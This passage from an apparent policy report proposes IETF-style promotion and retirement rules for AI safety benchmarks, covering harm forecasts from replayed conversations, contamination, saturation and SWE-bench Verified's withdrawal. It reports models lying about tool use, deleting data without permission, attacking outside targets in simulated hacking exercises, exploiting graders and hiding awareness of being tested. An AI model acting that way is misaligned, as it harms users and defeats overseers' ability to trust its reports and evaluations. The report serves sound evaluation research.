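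Experts sometimes can't agree on what the test should measure. One of Li and colleagues' five developers, a mental health researcher, said that even psychiatrists struggle to identify harm within their own field. He had to hold training sessions and several rounds of labeling to get enough agreement among his expert labelers. Another developer thought benchmarks should record such disagreement instead of trying to remove it. Either approach can work, but the specification has to state whose judgment counts. Otherwise a benchmark could predict harm as psychiatrists see it but not what patients complain about, and nobody would know whether it had passed.

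### Forecasts checked against real traffic

Most scores are not estimates of how often a harm will occur, so they can't be checked as predictions of its frequency. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both a test score and an estimated frequency for harassment. GPT-5.5 broke the company's policy on about 18% of a set of deliberately difficult prompts, but on an estimated 0.056% of ordinary conversation turns, about 300 times less often. The card warns that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

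To estimate the ordinary rate before a release, OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
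3. An automated search looks through the replies for new kinds of bad behavior.
4. A grader model labels the replies for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of behavior, from sexual content to lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had changed their software after the model came out. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterward.

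The replays predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. OpenAI reports that half of all forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. For example, if the true rate were 10 bad replies in 100,000, such a forecast would be between about 7 and 15. The next table shows how many of the GPT-5.4 forecasts beat two alternatives.

| Change in the real rate | Replays beat the challenging prompts | Replays beat an assumption of no change |
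|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Smaller | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All behaviors | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The last column matters most for promotion. Anyone can assume, without running any tests, that a new model will behave like the old one. Over all 20 behaviors, the replays were no more accurate than this assumption. They did better when a rate changed a lot, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A benchmark's predictions should be compared with the same assumption, and Williams and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this comparison even though their method did no better overall.

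The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

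The study has two weaknesses as a model for others. First, the same grader labels the replayed and the real conversations, so any harm it overlooks will be missing from both, and the forecast will look correct. Second, only the developer has the conversations. To test what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they could use the replays to pick the better of two models 64% of the time. These forecasts are much less accurate than the developer's own, but an outside evaluator could use them to check a company's claims.

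Forecasts are only worth publishing if somebody can check them later. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated GPT-5.5's harassment rate at 56 per 100,000 turns. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave 8.6 per 100,000 for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI measured both models with the July version of its software, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from changes to the software. OpenAI acknowledges that it couldn't fairly check its April forecasts because of these changes. A company that changes its measuring software should keep the old version running until the outcomes have been measured.

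One forecast in the July card did prove accurate. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

Replays also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is a problem in most safety tests because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use, it identified almost all the ordinary test records correctly. It mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests, and OpenAI reports about the same rate for replayed conversations.

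Coding agents are harder to convince that a replayed task is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger gap than chance would explain. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The gap in flagged actions was about as wide in tasks where neither model showed such awareness. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the gap, although Astra may sometimes have recognized a test without writing it down.

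Real use can also reveal behavior that the tests leave out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and reports that better results on those tests led to safer behavior in use. A benchmark body should want this kind of evidence, but with numbers, which the paper doesn't include.

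### From a model's output to actual harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's replies is not a forecast of harm. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, make this distinction between a system's immediate output and its longer-term effects on people, and argue that benchmarks capture only the output. Yu and colleagues show how much has to be added to get from one to the other. They estimate what a medium-sized chatbot service might pay each year because users trick GPT-4 Turbo into infringing copyright:

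0.6% × 1% × 0.2% × 3.6 million × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

The yearly cost is the product of the benchmark's failure rate, the share of queries that try such a trick, the share of infringements that end in legal action, the number of queries a year, and the average damages. Yu and colleagues round the result to $10,000 and offer it only as an illustration. The benchmark supplies one of the five factors, and the others can change the result far more. With damages at the high end of their range, about $2.9 million, the yearly cost would be roughly 90 times higher.

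The number of users can also outweigh differences between models. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses about suicide attempts 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%.

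To be promoted to a standard, a benchmark should have to produce scores that predict what models do in real use, with people checking a sample of the labels. It would be unfair to make its developers predict lawsuits or market shares. Estimates of the harm caused by a model's behavior belong in the applicability statement, because that harm depends on who uses the model and how.

### Harms too rare to wait for

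When a harm is very serious, such as a model helping people make biological weapons, a benchmark for it shouldn't have to wait for real cases before it becomes a standard. A record without failures also proves little. If a million conversations contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

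Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for this afterward. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns pathogens, and the model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 of those. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would include about 200 on pathogens and almost certainly no failure. If the evaluators instead replayed 200,000 conversations about pathogens, without sending the new answers to anyone, they would expect 20 failures. They could then multiply 20/200,000 by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate, one in ten million.

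This works only if the evaluators know which conversations to sample. It also misses requests that people will make only once a model is good enough to help with them. Williams and colleagues have not yet tried it and recommend other kinds of testing for the rarest risks.

Another substitute is to study the steps that lead to a disaster. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has placed safeguards along the whole chain. Evaluators can test each safeguard without waiting for a disaster, but combining the results is risky. If three safeguards each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three, but if one trick defeats all three, the rate could be one in 100. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately and still made many of the same mistakes, so evaluators should test the safeguards together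 before multiplying their failure rates.

Evaluators can also put a model in a simulated emergency. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, so the institute couldn't tell how it would treat real ones.

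Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty in the same release. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety factor from engineering. If a test finds one failure in 10,000, a company might plan for one in 1,000. This is prudent, but the size of the factor would be a guess until someone compared forecasts with outcomes for more common harms.

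These substitutes can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. A test for catastrophic harm could therefore become a standard only for deciding when to add safeguards or delay a release. Its applicability statement would let a company or regulator use a bad score as a fixed trigger for either step, but a good score would not be sufficient grounds for release, however long the test had been in use. Even a provisional benchmark can delay a release, so there would be time to gather the evidence.

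### A form for the operational experience report

A report on a benchmark's use should be short and have a named author, like an IETF implementation report. It should contain counts rather than the text of conversations, so that a company can complete it without exposing its users.

The main danger is that companies will publish only the forecasts that came true. They should send each forecast to the benchmark body before the release, and the body should publish it later whatever the outcome. A failed forecast shouldn't rule out promoting a benchmark, because the failure may reveal a fault the authors can fix. But before promoting it, the body should want successful forecasts from at least two organizations that built neither implementation. The entries below are invented.

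| Item | Example for the refusal test |
|---|---|
| Test, version and scope | Refusal test 1.2, for English-language chatbots |
| User and period | A company that built neither implementation; nine models in 12 months |
| Decisions | Delayed one release by three weeks after a refusal rate of 84%; the company's threshold was 90% |
| Forecast sent in before release | The new model will give dangerous help in 10 of every 100,000 conversations |
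| Outcome, by the same measurement | 12 per 100,000, in a sample of one million; two people checked 200 of the labels |
| Free alternative | Assuming no change from the old model would have given 20 per 100,000 |
| General ability | Correlation of 0.35 with refusal rates across the nine models; a forecast based on ability alone would have given 17 per 100,000 |
| Harms the test missed | Six cases of help with fraud, each spread over several messages; the test uses single messages |
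| Rare, severe harms | No failures seen, which is not evidence of safety; the company tests knowledge of pathogens separately |
| Changes to the measurement | New grader in month eight; the company ran the old one alongside it until the last outcome was in |
| Author and interests | A named employee; the company paid for the work and sells the models |

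## Limiting, revising and retiring tests that wear out

A network protocol usually becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Each new mail server, for example, gives the others one more place to send messages. But heavy use can ruin a public benchmark. The more people run it and discuss its answers online, the more likely its items are to end up in training data, and the more developers gain by improving their models on exactly what it measures. The IETF requires widespread deployment before it promotes a specification, but by the time a benchmark has been used that widely, many developers have probably seen its items.

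### How test items get into training data

Contamination can happen without anyone intending it. A team publishes its benchmark's prompts and answers online, and other people copy them, write about them and post solutions. Later, a developer trains a model on web text that includes some of this material. The model can then answer from memory, which raises its score even if its ability hasn't improved.

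Memorized answers make a model look more dangerous on a test of hacking ability but safer on a refusal test. The model may learn to refuse the test's 200 prompts and still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

One way to look for contamination is to test models on items too new to have been in their training data. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for that model, OpenAI describes a second version of the benchmark built from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all from June to August 2026.

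| Model | Original ExploitBench (%) | Flaws from June to August 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5 | 5.5 |

Contamination may explain only part of these gaps. The new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. A limit of 300 turns also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which was 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Whatever the reason, a perfect score on the old flaws was a poor predictor of Astra's performance on recent ones.

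### Scores that reach the ceiling

A benchmark can saturate even if its items never leak. Models improve until the best ones get nearly everything right, and then which model comes first depends on a handful of items. If the answer key is wrong for some of those items, the ranking may be meaningless.

A test can wear out much faster than informed people expect. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some of the increase may come from Epoch AI's correction of the problems in June, which raised every model's score.

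Other forecasters did better at first. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But few people expected the test to be nearly finished nine months later. Epoch AI's list of publications, *AI in math*, includes "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models" from October 2025 and "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks" from May 2026.

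Todd thinks he went wrong partly by treating percentage points as equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If the best model scores 10% on a test, its score is only three doublings from 80%, so a test that seems to have years left may wear out sooner.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems in that part private, and Astra apparently solved 40 of those 41, so the next model can beat it by one problem at most.

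Safety scores can saturate too. OpenAI tested whether models attack something they shouldn't when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra did attack outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises. If every new model gets a perfect score on a safety test, the test can still catch a model that has become worse, but it can't show which of two models with perfect scores is safer.

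### Models that recognize a test

Tests often contain clues such as invented company names or an implausibly easy opportunity to misbehave. A model may detect from these clues that it is probably being tested, because its training included descriptions of similar tests or taught it what graded tasks look like. The score becomes misleading only if the model then behaves differently, which is much harder to check than whether it detected the test.

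Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized it was being tested, both in its internal activity and in its written output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. The internal signs were present in 6.8% of individual turns and unclear in another 9.4%. The model mentioned the possibility in only 1.1% of turns, so anyone relying on the written output would have missed most of the recognition.

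Anthropic's later system cards show that the problem persists. Anthropic calls the rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 "significant" and says that the model does not always put this awareness into words. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

The evidence that recognition changes behavior is more limited. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the Mythos 5 card, describes coding tasks on which a model might try to trick the grader. In about 24% of these training episodes, the model showed hidden awareness that it was being graded, and in 6% it tried to exploit this. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code itself. These were training tasks, so the result may not apply to a model deciding whether to help with a crime.

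A developer may have to withdraw a test even without proof that behavior changed. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained that the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and that the results might not represent its behavior in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). All the scenarios were variants of three stories, which probably made them easier to recognize.

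*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats whether a model detects a test and whether it then behaves differently as separate questions. It warns that if models behave better when they detect a test, safety scores become "optimistic upper bounds". A bad score would still be informative, because the model misbehaved even though it may have known it was being tested.

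### SWE-bench Verified, from recommendation to withdrawal

In SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, a model receives the code of a real Python project and a report of a problem, and must write a fix. The project's own programmers had already solved each problem. The model's fix must pass hidden tests that failed before the programmers' repair, as well as tests that check whether everything else still works.

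OpenAI used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, as one sign of how well models could work without supervision. But its staff found tasks that were almost impossible. One required a warning message with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. An unfair test like this makes a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

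OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, its model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

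Developers soon reported SWE-bench Verified scores with most major releases. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Forecasters took such scores at face value. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow" because AI 2027 had predicted 85% by mid-2025.

Faulty tasks probably explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that found serious faults in about 82. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem report. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three. If no model could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, only 2.7 percentage points above a model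 at 80.9%.

Some models had learned details that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it.

OpenAI then checked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task, and allowed it 15 turns to get the same details out of three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each one revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Gemini could recite details of the problem and its fix from a task's identification number alone.

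The probe doesn't measure how much any score rose because of memory. But the 31 nearly impossible tasks were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, instead. The same probe had found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI retracted the recommendation four and a half months later, on 8 July 2026, after discovering the broken tasks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, OpenAI said, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some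 models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

A second team's results would not have exposed the broken tasks. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes reproducing OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 in a different framework. Both organizations used the same tasks, so their matching scores showed that the software worked but not that the tasks were sound.

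OpenAI reported Astra's results on several coding tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and a private test of moving databases, but did not name any one of them as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. Astra led on the first two but was just behind Claude Fable 5 on the main part of FrontierCode. Using several tests reduces the damage when one fails, but a release policy with a fixed threshold on SWE-bench Verified would have had no test to replace it.

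### Would a test expire before it qualified?

Under the illustrative three-level ladder, a benchmark needs a second implementation to become provisional and then a year of outside use to become a standard. Suppose the second team needs four months to build its version, and the comparison and corrections take another two. With the year of use and a four-week last call, promotion would take about 19 months. That is much faster than the IETF's one-way delay metric, which took more than 16 years.

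| Benchmark | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From release until OpenAI stopped reporting it | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath | Best score rose from about 2% to 94% | About 20 months |

SWE-bench Verified would have expired a month before it qualified as a standard. FrontierMath would have become a standard just as the best models were finishing it. SWE-Bench Pro would have been provisional for about two months before the best score reached 80%.

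These are all tests of ability on which companies compete, so they may wear out faster than a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. But even for a test that wears out more slowly, much of its useful life would pass before it became a standard. Cutting the year of outside use to six months would help a little, but it would sacrifice the evidence that matters most. It makes more sense to promote to a standard something that lasts longer than a fixed list of questions.

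### Promoting the method and replacing the items

The body could give standard status to a method, with rules for writing new items and for running and scoring them. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench when it kept the task and found 20 newer flaws. If the method stays the same, experience with earlier items is still somewhat relevant.

Replacing a benchmark's prompts makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a model refuses 92% of last year's prompts and 87% of this year's, it may have memorized the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Running older models on the new prompts doesn't show which explanation is right, because those models may have memorized the old prompts too.

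The refusal test's developers could write 2,000 prompts at once, divide them at random into four batches of 500, and publish one batch every six months. Random division should make the batches about equally difficult. At a refusal rate near 90%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points between two batches. If a model did much better on a published batch than on a sealed one, contamination would be the likely reason. With 20 models, one might show a gap that large by luck, so evaluators should check a suspicious result on another sealed batch.

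Sealed batches written in advance won't contain jailbreaks that people invent later, and they don't prevent saturation. The benchmark's developers would occasionally have to write harder prompts and accept a break in the series of scores. They could link the old and new series by running both sets of prompts on the same models for a while.

Replacing items also changes what a second implementation has to include. If the rules for writing items are part of the standard, a second team should write its own prompts from them and get a similar refusal rate. This tests the specification more strictly, because teams using the same prompts can't discover that the rules for writing them are vague, but it needs more data. With 500 separate prompts each and a harm rate near 12%, two equally good implementations would need a margin of about six points, instead of two, to have an 80% chance of passing.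 The teams could first compare their software on shared prompts, where a narrow margin is practical, and then use a wider margin to compare results from their separately written prompts.

### Hidden and generated items

Keeping items secret slows contamination but doesn't prevent saturation. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private, and models still reached 94%.

Secrecy is also incomplete, since OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, as one would expect if the access had helped. But on the hardest problems, the model solved 25% of those OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI didn't have. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that OpenAI's access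 helped the model.

When a benchmark's questions are secret, a second team can write its own harness and choose its own judge, but both teams depend on the owner's questions, so somebody else has to check them.

A different compromise is to use a generator, a program that produces new test items from rules. Two teams that give the same generator the same starting number get identical prompts, so they can easily compare harnesses. Each team can also write its own generator from the specification to test whether the rules are clear. Scores remain comparable over time as long as the rules stay the same. But developers can also run the generator and train a model on thousands of similar items without using any from the test. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the pattern.

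Another option is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, which contains 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved the month before. A computer checks the proofs, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. However, each problem can be used only once, because its solution may enter the training data of later models. This approach suits mathematics and newly discovered software flaws, but not refusal tests, which have no equivalent of an unsolved problem.

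OpenAI recommends putting public items in password-protected files and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers recognize test material and filter it out of training data. These precautions take little effort, but they depend on developers applying the filter.

### Status that lapses and triggers for demotion

The IETF already expires documents automatically, but only those without formal status. Under the 2026 draft of its rules by Salz and Bradner, an Internet-Draft is marked as expired if nobody changes it for more than six months. Standards have no such limit. The IETF never carried out the annual review that might have served as one, and later dropped it.

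A benchmark's status could lapse after six months unless someone submitted new evidence. Any new version of an Internet-Draft restarts its six-month clock, even if it only corrects punctuation, so a benchmark body should require new results rather than edits. For the refusal test, this might mean running a sealed batch on several current models, reporting how much the scores differ from those on the published batch, and showing that the test still separates good models from bad ones. The test wouldn't need a new second implementation if the method hadn't changed, since both teams could run their existing software on the new batch.

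Six months is a guess, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than six months after making it. Expiry could also cause a good test to lose its status when its authors change jobs, so the body could let anyone renew a test, including the second team.

The body should act on some faults before the renewal date. It could state in advance what would lead to a demotion, as in this invented set of rules for the refusal test.

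| Problem | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A model scores over 4 points better on published prompts than on sealed ones, confirmed on a second sealed batch | Its published-batch score no longer counts; if several models are affected, the body retires the batch |
| Saturation | The three best models are closer to 100% than the share of faulty items | People may use the test only to detect models that have become worse |
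| Evaluation awareness | Models recognize the test in more than 20% of runs, or behave better when they do | A bad score still counts; a good score can't support a release |
| Faulty items | An audit finds errors in more than 5% of items | The test returns to draft until the authors have corrected it |

The standards body should set the rules for limiting, revising or retiring a test before any models are scored. A company whose model has just failed will have a motive to find fault with the test, and some of its complaints may be correct. If the triggers for action are already fixed, the body can act on those complaints without appearing to favor the company.

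The trigger for evaluation awareness is the hardest to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that could help by estimating how easily models can tell a particular benchmark from real use. It works with any test written for Inspect. The benchmark body would still have to find out whether models behave differently when they recognize the test. Evaluators could suppress the internal signs of awareness and run the test again, as Anthropic describes in its system card for Mythos Preview, but this requires access to the model's internals. Without it, they could make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse.

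When models recognize a test, the safest course is to treat good scores with suspicion until evaluators know whether recognition affected the scores. Demoting the test entirely would discard useful evidence of bad behavior.

### Historic status and starting again

The IETF labels a specification Historic when a newer one has replaced it or it is otherwise obsolete. Anyone may request the change, and the IESG decides after the same last call as for other status changes. The document stays in the archive. It makes sense to treat a worn-out benchmark the same way, because researchers will want the old prompts and scores, and everyone else will see from the label that it is obsolete.

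Such labels are rare for AI tests. Li and colleagues, in their study of safety benchmark developers, point out that there is no systematic way to mark a benchmark as past its useful life, as deprecation notices do for software libraries. Epoch AI has made a start by displaying the word "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where the results remain available. It also kept the first version of FrontierMath online when it corrected that benchmark.

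The IETF usually retires a standard after its successor has arrived. Under Salz and Bradner's draft, a new version of an Internet Standard must go through the whole process like a new specification. Once the new version reaches the top level, the old one normally becomes Historic, although both can remain standards if many people still depend on the old one. This overlap helps users because the old protocol works as well as ever while they wait.

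A worn-out test is misleading while a replacement is being proven, so the standards body should be able to retire it without a successor. A company with a threshold on the test would then need to rely on other evidence for a while. That is inconvenient, but a proven replacement could take a long time to arrive. Within five months, OpenAI stopped recommending its first choice to replace SWE-bench Verified.

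The rule that a new version must restart the promotion process would also be too strict if it applied to every new batch of prompts. If promotion takes 19 months and a new batch comes out every six months, no version would qualify. The body could instead require both teams to compare their implementations on each new batch, and let the record of outside use carry over as long as the method stayed the same.

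A new method should start again as a draft. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third generation of a series of reasoning tests, each expanding on the one before. The third generation measures how well a model explores an unfamiliar environment and works out its own goals. According to OpenAI's figures, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the second generation and 30.2% on the third, while Astra scored 95.0% and 99.9%, with two harness settings changed for the third. No simple adjustment for difficulty would convert one set of scores into the other, so experience with the second generation is little evidence of whether the third predicts anything.

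The same choice would arise if a new version of the refusal test used long conversations instead of single messages. The new version would begin as a draft, and the old one could keep its status until it met one of the triggers or nobody renewed it. The old version would then become Historic, and anyone quoting its scores would have to give the date and the label.

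## Who would grant the status and what it would be used for

Before the refusal test could become provisional, somebody would have to accept its specification, check that the second team had worked independently and judge the results. Somebody would also have to hear objections and withdraw the status when the test was no longer useful. If one group did all of this, it would rule on complaints about its own decisions. The IETF splits the work among several groups, and a benchmark body could copy much of that arrangement.

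### How the IETF divides the decisions

The last column is an illustration.

| Task | Who does it at the IETF | Who could do it for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a specification | A working group or an individual recommends it; the IESG decides | The authors apply; a panel decides |
| Check independence | The applicants explain how they meet the criteria; the IESG reviews the explanation | An examiner with no ties to either team reads their disclosures |
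| Judge the evidence | The IESG, which may commission an outside review | The panel, with a statistician and an expert on the harm in question |
| Hear objections | Anyone may comment during the last call; appeals can go beyond the IESG | The same, with a separate appeals panel |
| Withdraw the status | The IESG, after another last call | The panel, or nobody if the status simply expires |

The people who write an IETF specification can recommend it but can't approve it. Under Salz and Bradner's 2026 draft, the IESG may choose a different level from the one the writers requested, or send the document back. But the IESG can't publish anything on the IETF's behalf without the participants' consensus, so it has to take the last call seriously.

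Someone who thinks a working group ignored their views or made a serious technical mistake complains first to the group's chair, then to the area director, then to the whole IESG. The final appeal is to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee that can annul an IESG decision but can't replace it with its own. Complaints that the rules themselves are unfair go to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organization.

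The limit on the IAB's power is worth copying, because a benchmark appeals panel that could cancel a promotion but not grant one would be no use to a company trying to get its favorite test promoted. The IETF gives people two months to appeal but sets no fixed deadline for answering them, so its timing would need to change. An unresolved appeal should block a benchmark's promotion but not its demotion, since a faulty test goes on misleading people while the panel deliberates.

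The IETF also keeps a public record of its minutes, its mailing lists and every written contribution to a standard, so outsiders can see which company objected to what. NIST, by contrast, did not plan to publish the comments it received on its draft guide to benchmark evaluations, although they may be subject to public disclosure. A benchmark body should publish the same kinds of records as the IETF, except for dangerous test items and users' private data. The appeals panel would still need access to this withheld material to rule on disputes about it.

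### Why an AI developer might want a weak test

A company that sells mail software loses customers if its product can't exchange messages with everyone else's. It may fight hard for its own design in the working group, but once the group settles on a protocol, the company has a strong interest in implementing it correctly.

An AI developer gains much less from running a safety test correctly than a company gains from implementing a protocol correctly. If the test's judge overlooks harmful answers, the model looks safer and the product still works. The oversight mostly harms people outside the company. Developers may therefore adopt a test because it is lenient, so wide adoption is much weaker evidence for a safety test than for a protocol.

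A developer can also benefit from a choice of several sound tests. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 88%, and a customer requires at least 90%. On one test of 200 prompts, the model would reach 90% by luck about 23% of the time. If the developer ran five equally demanding tests and reported only the best score, that score would reach 90% about 72% of the time. The developer wouldn't have to falsify anything, and each test could have passed its comparison with a second implementation.

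To prevent a company from running several tests and reporting only the best result, the customer or regulator could name the test. Alternatively, the company could register its choice before running the test, and the benchmark body could publish every registered result. The IETF has no such rule because implementers gain nothing by implementing several mail protocols and reporting only one.

Developers have some reasons to want a demanding test. A company with a safer model would like customers to see the difference and would like to expose a rival's exaggerated claims. A rival can therefore sometimes be a useful second implementer. But all developers might prefer a test that every current model passes, so at least one of the two teams should come from outside the industry.

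### What the existing organizations do

No existing organization grants a status like the one described here, but several do part of the work.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that began with benchmarks of computing speed, comes closest to running a safety benchmark as a standard. Its benchmark, AILuminate, tests chatbots with prompts in 12 categories of hazard and gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons developed it with support from the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI. Anyone could join the working group, though most members were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led eight workstreams, and the group decided by consensus on design questions such as which hazards to cover. MLCommons contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions.

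This process looks a lot like that of an IETF working group, but no equivalent of the IESG had to approve the result. It relied on consensus, and release did not require a second implementation. Ghosh and colleagues call version 1.0 an "industry standard", but under the illustrative levels it would be a draft until another team had rebuilt it and compared scores.

AILuminate already has much of what a second team would need. Its written assessment standard defines the hazards and explains which responses count as violations. Separate sets of practice and hidden prompts let developers prepare without seeing the real test. The judge is a group of specially trained language models, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check it. Another team could use the assessment standard to write its own prompts and train its own judge, then test the same chatbots.

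The weak point is the involvement of model developers. Employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, which all develop models, helped write the paper, and one of the three chairs works at Google. MLCommons says its board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Developers should take part because they know a great deal about how models fail, but they shouldn't decide whether the evidence is good enough to promote a benchmark.

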